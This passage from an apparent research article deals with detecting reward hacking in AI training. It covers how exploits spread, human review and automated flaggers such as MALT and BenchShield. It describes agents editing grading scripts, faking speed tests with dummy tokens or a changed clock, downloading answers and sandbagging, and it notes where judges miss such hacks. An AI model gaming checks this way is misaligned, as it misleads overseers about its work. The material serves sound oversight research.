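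Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks grow slowly but are still unsafe, and that no hack is too rare to grow. The evidence for the second claim is thin. The rarest word, "Tuesday", started at 16 times the prevalence in the running example. Its starting rate is also uncertain, because all the published rates are consistent with counts out of 640 outputs, in which case "Tuesday" had appeared once.

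How fast the exploit spread also depended on how hard the honest task was. In another set of experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the model also had to satisfy formatting rules. When it received credit only for satisfying every rule, which it almost never managed, the word reached half of the outputs in 38 steps. When it could improve gradually on seven rules, the word took 77 steps to reach half. An exploit spreads faster when honest work no longer raises the reward, so it is worth reading extra trajectories from tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

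Coding runs are less regular. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded every step of 325 training runs on programming problems, with over 19 million attempts. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function and making it pass. In the others, it could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the problem. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

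The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset, and some models that hacked more before training reached it later. For the same starting model, the onset also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. More attempts could make it earlier, probably because they made an early discovery more likely. Presenting easy problems first also tended to make it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in the run, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

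The simulator works with log-odds, like the logistic model, but tracks each problem separately and lets a hack on one problem affect the odds on others. Fitted to ten runs of a small model, it predicted the median onset for eight training set-ups of a larger one with an average error of 11%. Predicting the median of five real runs from five others of the same set-up gave an average error of 24%, so even a team that has run the same training several times can't predict precisely when an exploit will take over.

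Some exploits never become common. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit a faulty reward during training. The paper also tested models that were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed the hack. These models still hacked at a rate close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but all of them learned to do it within 100 steps, and two reached peak hacking rates between 80 and 90%.

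EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models on them. It suspects that these models don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. In a separate experiment, it fine-tuned models on 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others without asking for hacks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

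### What growth does for a small sample

These runs support a limited version of the growth argument. When an exploit carries over from task to task, it can rise from under 1% to half of all attempts in tens of steps, and reviewers who check a modest sample at each step will very probably catch it. But they may catch it too late to keep the model from learning the exploit.

In the illustrative case, with steps of 25,000 trajectories, the agent would have used the exploit about 3,800 times by step 101. The 95% mark would come 66 steps before the exploit reached half of all attempts. With a doubling time of three steps, as in Prime Intellect's faster runs, reading 20 trajectories a step would reach the 95% mark at a prevalence of about 3%, 15 steps before the halfway point. Training continues while people read, and reading 20 trajectories takes ten hours even at half an hour each. If reviewers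 are 15 steps behind in the faster case, half of the new attempts already contain the exploit when they report it.

Repairing the task at that point stops further reward for the exploit but doesn't remove what the model has learned. The team has to train the behaviour out or return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). It also has to keep the affected trajectories out of later training data, because the *Countdown-Code* result suggests that a 1.2% share is enough to prepare a new model to hack.

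OpenAI's goblin problem shows how long this can take outside a small experiment. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but it didn't consider the level alarming. It found the reward responsible only after GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy setting.

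Exploits confined to a few tasks are harder to find because they stay rare overall, even when the agent uses them at every opportunity. If the flaw exists in one task out of 1,000, the exploit can appear in at most 0.1% of attempts. Once it reaches that level, reviewers reading 20 random attempts per step would need about 150 more steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. Reading one attempt from each task would be certain to find it within 1,000 reads. If the flaw existed in only one task out of 10,000, random reading at the same pace would take about 1,500 steps.

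Whether an exploit spreads beyond the prompts or problems where it began has to be tested for each model and task. The goblin habit did spread. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Deng and colleagues estimated how strongly a rewarded hack on each problem encourages hacking on the others. The problems with the strongest estimated effect included some where the model had hard-coded answers. Hard-coded answers were much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions at the start, but they eventually became the dominant behaviour. A team with such estimates could review trajectories from the problems with the strongest effect more often.

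Teams can also plant easily hackable problems in an evaluation set, where exploits should appear early, and watch the hacking rate on them. EleutherAI, which has proposed this, calls the problems canaries. It remains to be tested whether canaries give a useful warning, and they may give none for models that don't carry hacks from one problem to another. EleutherAI has also tried steering a model toward suspected exploits while they are still too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

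### Searching checkpoints for the onset

Once reviewers find an exploit, they need to know when it began so they can choose a checkpoint to return to and decide which data to discard. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could use training logs to work out when an exploit began.

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric. This allows training on open-ended work such as health advice, but the model being trained can learn to exploit biases in the judge. The researchers planted one known bias per run by having a second judge add up to 0.5 points when an answer contained a target feature, such as particular words, friendly closing phrases, praise of the answer itself or a fixed three-part format.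 They also recorded the score without this bonus, so they could see when it diverged from the training reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter model in eight such settings, and it learned to exploit the bias in six.

The onset in each run was estimated with 12 combinations of two thresholds. The bonus had to raise the average reward by 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 points, and the feature had to appear in 15, 20, 25 or 30% of the top-scoring answers. The reference onset was the step that the most combinations gave, and the interval from the earliest to the latest estimate showed how uncertain it was. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. The interval was only four steps wide in one run but 142 steps wide in the run with the format bias, where the feature spread gradually.

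The detection agent saw the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the honest scores or the planted bias. It could read answers from any step, count features, run its own code and keep notes on its hypotheses. The better version of the agent missed the reference onset by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though the agent's answer for that run was still inside the interval. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs missed by 198 to 420 steps.

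Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed sampling schedule, in which a language model read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. The main reason is probably that the model judged each step separately, and a friendly closing line looks harmless unless the reader knows that earlier answers didn't have one. The small sample probably mattered less, because the features spread quickly in those three runs and the 48 examples very likely included many instances. The comparison with the detection agent was also uneven, since the agent used about 17 times as much text, although it still cost only about five cents per run.

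The successful searches examined followed a pattern called bracket-and-shrink. The agent sampled early, middle and late steps and looked for something that had changed. In one health run, it noticed that answers had begun to end with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. It measured how often the phrase appeared at several steps, found two between which the frequency rose sharply, and closely checked the steps in that range. It reported step 91, which matched the reference onset exactly. In another run, the clue was a group of words related to "empower", and the agent's answer was off by one step.

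The failed search compared only the first and last checkpoints. The agent correctly recognised the hack in the last one, but reported step 631, where the exploit was obvious, as the onset. The reference onset was step 116. Agents allowed few tool calls often made a similar mistake and reported a step near the end of the run. Allowing more calls generally helped, but an agent could still confuse the planted feature with a general drift towards longer or friendlier answers.

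Each of the study's six test runs contained one planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. Most of the biases left recognisable words or layouts in the text, and subtler exploits may need closer comparison or human review, according to the study. The agent sometimes located the onset of an exploit well but misdescribed the exploit itself. One version of the agent dated the onset of self-praise in a health run to within a step of the reference but labelled it a formatting template.

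The reference onsets also describe behaviour that was already common among top-scoring answers. At a prevalence of 15%, a person who reads 20 answers will see at least one example 96% of the time. A binary search over 600 checkpoints takes about ten checks, so a person could finish the search by reading around 200 answers. If the exploit never rose above 1%, each check would require reading 299 answers, or about 3,000 for the whole search.

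## What a human reader misses in a long trajectory

A reader can miss an exploit in a sampled trajectory by skipping the part where it happens, reading the command without realising what it does, or understanding it and considering it acceptable. Each of these lowers the reader's sensitivity s. Experiments on image search suggest that s may also fall as exploits become rarer, in which case the rarest exploits are harder to find than calculations with a fixed s imply.

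### One command among 264

HackBench is a collection of 169 trajectories that Li and colleagues assembled to test whether language models can locate reward hacks. They come from 13 machine-learning research tasks, and every trajectory contains a hack. Their median length is just over a million characters. The median number of commands is 264, and the median number of hacking commands is one. A few trajectories contain far more hacking commands, up to 383, which raises the mean to 7.8. A reader who spends 11 hours on a trajectory of 264 commands has two and a half minutes for each command and its output, or less than seven seconds if they spend half an hour.

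Many of the hacks make sense only to someone who knows the task. In one example, the agent edits the grading script to keep the result from the best random seed instead of the mean over all seeds. In another, an agent that is supposed to speed up a language model's responses returns dummy tokens during the speed test, which raises the measured throughput from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

Only 41 of the 169 cases are natural. Agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and their hacks were of only a few types. For the other 128 cases, a language model inserted hacking commands into an existing trajectory and changed any later terminal output that the commands would have affected. Two other models audited each result, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed.

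To find the natural hacks, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol screen each transcript in eight chunks, each about 130,000 characters long for a trajectory of median length. People then audited the candidates. They could discard false alarms, but they never saw the hacks the model missed, so the 41 natural cases are probably easier to find than natural hacks in general.

HackBench has scores for eight language models but none for human readers. Each model had to list the hacking commands in every trajectory. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it listed were correct. The weakest, GLM-5.2, found 33%, and 37% of those it listed were correct. A reader who spots one of eight hacking commands has caught the exploit but has only 12.5% recall, so these scores are not estimates of s. Every trajectory contains a hack, so the scores also don't measure how often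 a model would flag hacking in a trajectory that had none.

### Rare targets in image search

People searching pictures miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since reproduced the effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

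People can be much worse at spotting still rarer targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players saw other illegal items regularly, so the misses depended on how rare the particular item was. A reviewer who often sees agents delete tests might still overlook an unfamiliar exploit.

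The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a person can tell targets from other objects, written d′, and the criterion c, which reflects how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. (These papers call d′ sensitivity, but it isn't the s used here.) Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that rarity mainly raises the criterion and has little effect on d′.

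In the standard model, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

share of targets found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Suppose people miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and raise false alarms on 7% of the other pictures, so d′ is 2.95 and c is zero. Raising c to 0.95 increases the miss rate to 30% and reduces the false alarm rate to 0.8%. If only 1% of pictures contain a target, this lowers the share of wrong answers from 7% to about 1%. A stricter criterion therefore suits someone who wants the fewest wrong answers, but it is a poor choice for a reviewer of training runs, because a false alarm requires only a second look, while a missed exploit can keep earning reward.

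People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In baggage X-rays, they look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that there is nothing to find, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019). Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices, so experience doesn't seem to prevent it.

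The effect does not appear in every experiment. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argue in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses are hasty responses, which people catch when they can correct their last answer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

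### From pictures to trajectories

These experiments all used image searches, so applying their results to trajectories is an inference. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the image searches that had a time limit allowed 12 seconds or less. A trajectory can take hours to read, and the reader has to follow what the agent was doing while looking for something out of place. Hasty key presses are therefore unlikely to make a reader miss an exploit. Giving up early is a more plausible cause, especially after a few hundred trajectories without finding one.

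Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the opposite happened, and people began to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. Reviewers of trajectories seldom get feedback, because nobody knows the right answer. But feedback seems to produce the effect through people's expectations, and reviewers usually expect exploits to be rare anyway. After weeks without finding an exploit, a reviewer could plausibly start overlooking them or start treating legitimate shortcuts as exploits.

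The size of any effect is also hard to predict, because the prevalence in the running example is a hundredth of the lowest in the analysis by Caruso and colleagues. That analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications, with low prevalences between 1% and 30%.

Attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven changes that one research group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of pictures with many targets and giving feedback on them, but this also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards for different targets made people better at finding the rare ones, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did.

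The method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) would be the easiest for a review team to copy. It mixes known targets into the search and tells people whether they found them. For trajectories, the team would plant known exploits in the review queue, which would also let it measure s. The probes seem to work only if they share features with the real targets, which is hard to arrange for an exploit that nobody has seen. They may also be no better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

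### Agreement on what counts as an exploit

A reader who notices a suspicious command still has to decide whether it is an exploit. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian had three software engineers make this decision for coding trajectories written by a language model. The engineers rejected about 19% of the trajectories. The remaining 517, including 249 without a hack, make up the TRACE dataset.

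The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the human labelers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.776 on whether a trajectory contained a hack and 0.820 on the type of hack. The paper's main text gives only 0.82, which is easy to mistake for agreement on whether there was a hack. Cohen's kappa compares two people, but three people labeled the trajectories, and the paper doesn't explain how their labels were combined.

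If half of the trajectories contain a hack, TRACE's kappa of 0.776 means that two people agree on about 89% of them. That is good agreement, but it gives little reassurance about rare exploits. Suppose two readers make independent mistakes and each is right 94% of the time, on hacked and honest trajectories alike. Their kappa is about 0.77 when half of the trajectories are hacked. If only 0.01% are hacked, they still agree on 89% of trajectories, but their kappa falls to about 0.001 because almost everything they flag is a false alarm. Each reader would flag about 30 honest trajectories in a sample of 500.

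Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they catch exploits, since two people who overlook the same exploit also agree. The engineers also had an easier job than reviewers of agent training, because TRACE trajectories average about 26 messages and about half of the final set contain a hack. Their average difficulty rating was 2.5 out of 5, on a scale where 2 means a few minutes of review and 3 means about 15 minutes. They still rejected more of the examples in subjective categories, such as deliberately inefficient code. Reviewers are likely to disagree about similar cases, and writing down each decision helps the next reader apply the same rule.

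### What lower sensitivity costs

A reader with sensitivity s must read 1/s times as many trajectories as a reader who misses nothing to have the same chance of finding an exploit. In the running example, this gives the following figures.

| Sensitivity | Chance that 500 reads find an exploit | Reads for a 95% chance | Zero-find bound after 500 clean reads |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 4.9% | about 30,000 | 0.6% |
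| 70% | 3.4% | about 42,800 | 0.86% |
| 30% | 1.5% | about 99,900 | 2.0% |

At a sensitivity of 70%, the number of reads rises by a factor of 1.43, and at 30% by 3.3.

The number of reads needed rises faster if s falls as exploits become rarer. Suppose that trajectory readers did as well as the players in the illegal-items game, noticing 92% of exploits at 1% prevalence but only 27% at 0.1%. A 95% chance of finding an exploit would then take about 325 reads at the higher prevalence and 11,100 at the lower. That is 34 times as many, compared with ten times if s were fixed. These two percentages aren't a sound basis for planning a review, but they show that sensitivity measured on common exploits can greatly overstate sensitivity to rare ones.

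### Reading part of each trajectory

For a fixed number of hours, the best plan maximizes n × s, where n is the number of trajectories reviewed and s is the chance of spotting an exploit in a trajectory that contains one. Reading only part of each trajectory increases n but lowers s. Giving each trajectory two readers increases s, but fewer trajectories get reviewed.

To compare them, suppose the team has 5,500 hours. A full read takes 11 hours, and the reader spends the first hour learning the task and how the program scores it. A partial read takes 3.5 hours, which includes the same hour of preparation and covers a random quarter of the commands. Readers who read at least one of an exploit's commands recognise the exploit 70% of the time, and two readers miss exploits independently.

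| Reading plan | Trajectories read (n) | Sensitivity (s) | n × s | Chance of a find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full read, one reader | 500 | 70% | 350 | 3.4% |
| Full read, two readers | 250 | 91% | 228 | 2.2% |
| Quarter read, exploit in one command | 1,571 | 17.5% | 275 | 2.7% |
| Quarter read, exploit in eight commands | 1,571 | 63% | 990 | 9.4% |

If the exploit is a single command, reading a random quarter of each trajectory finds fewer exploits than reading whole trajectories. Without the hour of preparation, the two methods would find equally many, because the team could read from four times as many trajectories but would be a quarter as likely to see the command in each. With the preparation, the team can't get through four times as many. If the exploit takes eight commands scattered through the trajectory, a random quarter includes at least one of them 90% of the time, and partial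 reading finds nearly three times as many exploits as full reading.

The 70% recognition rate is probably too high for partial reads. Li and colleagues point out that a hack's steps are often spread across the transcript, and a reader who sees only a quarter of the commands may not be able to connect them. For the eight-command exploit, partial reads would still be the better choice unless recognition fell below about 25%.

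Reviewers may scroll past long stretches of a trajectory without realising it and be sure they have read the whole thing. Similarly, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search accuracy* (2025) cites estimates that 24 to 36% of the targets radiologists miss in mammograms are in areas they never searched. Software that records which parts of a trajectory reviewers opened would help a team distinguish missed exploits that nobody read from those that somebody read but didn't recognise.

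### When a second reader is worth more than a second trajectory

In the table, two readers per trajectory find fewer exploits than one reader with twice as many trajectories. If a trajectory has probability q of containing an exploit, a clean read by someone with sensitivity s lowers that probability to

q(1 − s)/(1 − qs)

Suppose a trajectory contains a rare exploit with probability q, and the first reader has a sensitivity of 70%. If that reader finds nothing, the probability that the trajectory contains the exploit falls to about 0.3q. A second reader would do better to read a new trajectory from the same pool, where the probability is still q. This holds even if the second reader is more skilled, because the same skill would be more likely to find an exploit in the unread trajectory.

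A second read can still be worthwhile if it is much faster than the first. If both readers are equally sensitive and their misses are independent, the second read must take less than 1 − s times as long as the first, where s is each reader's sensitivity. For an 11-hour first read, the limit is 7.7 hours at a sensitivity of 30% and 3.3 hours at 70%. Good notes from the first reader might make 3.3 hours possible, but the second read would be useless if those notes led the second reader to the same wrong conclusion.

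Once reviewers have read every flagged trajectory, rereading those is also a better use of their time than reading random ones for the first time. In the earlier flagger example, 80 of 1,080 flagged trajectories (7.4%) contained an exploit. If a reader who catches 70% of exploits finds nothing in a flagged trajectory, the chance that it contains one is still 2.3%, over 200 times the prevalence in the whole run. In a small evaluation, such as the earlier one with 400 trajectories, 500 reads are enough to read every trajectory once and 100 of them a second time.

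Second readers are most useful for checking suspected exploits. If a reader with a 6% false alarm rate flags 30 honest trajectories out of 500, an equally accurate second reader would clear all but about two of them. Even reading all 30 in full would add only 6% to the reading time. But requiring both readers to agree lowers s, here from 94% to 88%.

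## Screening every trajectory for known exploits

A program can scan all one million trajectories in the running example if someone can describe what it should look for. Teams often know of several exploits before a run starts, such as editing the tests, hard-coding the expected answers or copying a fix from later commits. The program can search each trajectory for fixed signs of these exploits, run extra checks on the agent's work and the machine it used, or give the trajectory to a language model with a description of the exploit. People still have to read what the program flags, and when exploits are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms.

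### Rules, held-out tests and LLM judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried all three approaches on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agent worked in a folder that held the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and edit everything in the folder, so it could pass by copying the expected answers or changing the tests.

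The simplest flagger was a rule that marked any run in which the agent edited or deleted a test file. This rule takes almost no compute and catches every such change, but some changes aren't exploits. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, deleted the test script in a few runs after writing a correct solution, probably because it had learned to clean up its own files. The rule also misses agents that only read the expected answers.

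Held-out tests can catch that agent. For each problem, the researchers set aside 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A solution that merely repeats the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Of the fourteen submissions with this result, seven were hacks, three used a shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcut solutions passed even the hidden tests, because the problem's test cases were weak. Held-out tests also can't detect a copied fix, because it is correct.

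An LLM judge is a language model that is given a description of the exploits and decides whether a submission contains one. *EvilGenie* gave its judge the problem statement and the agent's final code, and compared several models in this role on 308 submissions from two coding agents. Human reviewers had confirmed 12 of the submissions as hacks. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged three other submissions, so its sensitivity was 83% and its false positive rate 1%. Both misses and two of the three false positives were on problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, where people could also disagree.

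With only 12 hacks, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 52 to 98%. The interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.2 to 3%, or about 2,000 to 30,000 false alarms per million trajectories. The sensitivity estimate may also be too high. People reviewed 27 submissions, mostly ones that a flagger had marked, and apart from some spot checks the researchers assumed the rest were honest, so a hack that every method overlooked would not count as a miss.

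Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger codebases than on contest problems. Judges can also pass an exploit that their instructions don't describe. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that had permission to hack. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, they report that a panel of LLM reviewers cleared 33 of 505 confirmed hacks (6.5%).

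### Evidence from outside the transcript

A transcript records what the agent wrote and saw, but it may not show which files reached the scoring program or where the final score came from. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects this evidence from the infrastructure that runs the agent.

Before any agent starts, BenchShield examines the task's files and settings for ways that hidden answers could reach the agent or the agent could influence its own score. During a run, it records what the agent could read and change, what the agent submitted for scoring, and which program produced the score. It then applies fixed rules to these events. If the rules are inconclusive, separate LLM auditors each examine a small part of the evidence.

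In one example, agents had to work out which records in a telecom dataset belong to the same customer. Two agents earned full marks. One built a matching program from the records it had received, while the other downloaded the published answers and converted them to the required format. The submitted file looks the same in both cases, so a judge that sees only the final work can't tell them apart. The file also passes the fixed rules. The evidence is the download and what the agent did with it.

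The researchers tested BenchShield on 144 runs, 60 of which contained a deliberate exploit. It correctly attributed an exploit to the agent in 50 of the 60, wrongly classified the available exploit as unused in two, and gave no verdict in eight. Among the 84 honest runs, it wrongly flagged three and gave no verdict in ten. The paper's headline accuracy of 96% excludes the 18 runs without a verdict. If people read only the runs that BenchShield flags, its sensitivity is 83% and its false positive rate is 3.6%. If they also read the runs without a verdict, the figures are 97% and 15%.

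A language model that saw the task, transcript and score, but no evidence from the host machine, was right only 36% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where the check of the task files could not settle whether an agent had cheated.

The same research suggests that preventing exploits often takes less effort than finding them. Running the scoring program in a separate environment would have protected 82 to 95% of the vulnerable tasks against exploits of four of the seven types of weakness. It would not have helped with scoring criteria that accept the wrong work, or with scoring programs that count a crash as a pass.

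### What it costs to screen a million trajectories

The trajectories in the running example contain about 250 billion tokens, at a million characters per trajectory and four characters per token. The costs in the table are based on an assumed language model price of one dollar per million input tokens. The BenchShield figures are from Zheng and colleagues, and the totals follow from them.

| Flagger | Cost per trajectory | Cost for a million |
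|---|---|---|
| Search for a phrase or an edited file | far less than a cent | negligible |
| Held-out tests | the computing time to run them | depends on the tests |
| LLM judge, final work only (1,000 tokens) | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| LLM judge, whole trajectory | $0.25 | $250,000 |
| BenchShield, fixed rules only | under two minutes of computing | up to 33,000 machine-hours |
| BenchShield with LLM auditors | $5–10 | $5–10 million |

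Checking the task files costs about $2 per task, however many times agents attempt it. With 16 attempts per task, checking every task in the run once would cost about $125,000. BenchShield's headline figures, 77 to 100% of known exploit routes found, come from pooling five checks of each task. A single check found 66 to 95% on average.

A judge that reads whole trajectories costs about 250 times as much as one that reads only the final work. Skipping the middle would be a poor way to save money, because in the trajectories that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents typically first attempted an exploit 60% of the way through and first succeeded at 76%, after a stretch of legitimate work. Teams can save money more safely by running cheap checks on every trajectory and expensive ones only on those flagged, although an exploit missed at one stage won't reach the next.

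### Testing judges on real agent transcripts

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a set of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing flaggers. They come from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed behaviour that could distort an evaluation. METR presumed the other 8,229 were benign and estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. It tested its flaggers only on the reviewed transcripts.

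Most of the MALT transcripts with problem behaviour did not arise naturally. In 1,505 of them, METR instructed a model to sandbag, which means to do worse than it could on purpose, and then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. The dataset's 103 examples of reward hacking arose without prompting. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and people then checked each one. The dataset lacks exploits that all of these methods miss, so a flagger's sensitivity to hacks in general may be lower than its score on MALT.

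The judges read each transcript in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10. Every chunk included the first five messages so that the judge knew the task. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of benign transcripts, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms during a typical evaluation.

Some of the misses were obvious. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program instead changed the clock, so that the scoring program measured a thousandth of the true time. The agent left a comment explaining the trick. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of zero and described its optimizations as valid. During an evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found, by other means, a few clear hacks that its judges had failed to flag. Such misses are the reason to sample the unflagged set as well.

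### Fifty thousand flags for 80 exploits

Suppose that a flagger with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, close to METR's results, screens the million trajectories in the running example. It marks 80 of the 100 exploits. It also marks 5% of the 999,900 clean trajectories, or 49,995, so the list has 50,075 entries. With p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate,

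precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

which here is 80/50,075, or 0.16%. Only about one flag in 626 is right.

The flags still reduce how much reviewers have to read. If they read 500 randomly chosen flagged trajectories and recognise every exploit they read, they have a 55% chance of finding at least one, compared with 4.9% for 500 random trajectories from the whole run. If they notice only 70% of exploits, the chance with flagged trajectories falls to 43%. For a 95% chance, reviewers who recognise every exploit need to read about 1,840 flagged trajectories instead of 29,500 random ones. This is a 16-fold reduction, equal to the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

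Finding all 80 is much harder. At 11 hours each, the 50,075 flagged trajectories would take about 275 working years to read, and skimming them at half an hour each would take more than 12. The team also can't tell from the number of flags whether the run contains the exploit. A run without the exploit would produce about 50,000 flags, give or take 220 by chance, so 80 more would not stand out.

The same flagger can be far more precise in an evaluation where exploits are common. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5, and a monitor missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other runs. At those rates the monitor would have produced about 50 flags, 15 of them right, and a few people could read them all. Its precision would be 30%, compared with 0.16% in the running example. The two flaggers are nearly equally good, but hacks were more than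 200 times as common in METR's runs.

In an analysis published in 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the same base-rate argument to intrusion detection programs, which search computer activity for attacks. When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a program can be, even if the program detects every attack.

In the next table, the sensitivity stays at 80% and the false positive rate varies. The last two columns assume that reviewers read 500 of the flagged trajectories and notice every exploit in them.

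| False positive rate | Flags | Precision | Exploits found on average | Chance of at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No flagger | – | 0.01% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 50,075 | 0.16% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1% | 10,079 | 0.8% | 4 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1,080 | 7.4% | 37 | almost 100% |
| 0.042% | 500 | 16% | 80 | 100% |

Reviewers can read the whole list only if the flagger marks no more than 420 clean trajectories along with the 80 exploits. This requires a false positive rate of about 0.04%, less than a hundredth of the false positive rate at which METR reports its results.

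A team can improve its chance of finding the exploit without a better flagger by ignoring flags on failed attempts. If a fifth of the trajectories pass, including all 100 that contain the exploit, this leaves 10,075 flags at the same 5% false positive rate, and reading 500 of them gives a 98% chance of finding at least one case. However, the false positive rate might be higher among passing trajectories, so the team should measure it there.

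Adding a second flagger also shortens the list. If it has the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, running it on the 50,075 flagged trajectories would leave 64 exploits and about 2,500 false alarms. Reading 500 of the remaining trajectories would turn up 12 or 13 exploits on average. Using BenchShield's full audit as the second flagger would cost $250,000 to $500,000 instead of $5 to $10 million. But two language models may well be misled by the same thing, such as an ordinary search through a project's history, and the second would then remove far fewer false alarms than calculated here.

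### The top of the ranking

Researchers often summarise a flagger by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the flagger scores a randomly chosen trajectory with an exploit higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect flagger has an AUROC of 1. The best judge on MALT reached 0.96 for reward hacking.

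Two flaggers with the same AUROC can put very different numbers of exploits in the 500 trajectories that people will read. In an invented example, flagger A ranks 92 of the 100 exploits above every clean trajectory and ranks the other eight at random. Flagger B ranks all 100 exploits together, below 4% of the clean trajectories and above the other 96%. Both have an AUROC of 0.96. A's top 500 trajectories include at least 92 exploits, while B's include none because B ranks almost 40,000 clean trajectories ahead of the first exploit.

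Sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate is just as misleading here, because it makes B look better, with 100% against about 92% for A. A team that can read 500 trajectories should compare flaggers by how many exploits they place in the top 500, or by their sensitivity at the false positive rate that produces 500 flags.

Language models make this difficult because they seldom use the middle of a scale. METR found that its judges gave most transcripts a score at or near 0 or 10, although GPT-5 spread its scores more than the others. If thousands of trajectories share the top score, the team must pick among them at random, as in the 55% calculation. Averaging several judges' scores produces finer distinctions.

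Existing datasets are also too small to show whether a flagger is good enough. MALT has 1,014 transcripts that people confirmed as benign. A flagger with a false positive rate of 0.04% would most likely flag none of them, but by the rule of three, zero flags would only show that the rate is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, a run of a million trajectories would still produce 3,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 0.04% takes about 7,500 benign transcripts with no false alarms. Since exploits are so rare, a team could sample these transcripts at random from its own training run, but someone would have to read any that the flagger marks to check whether they are benign.

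### CAISI's search of its evaluation logs

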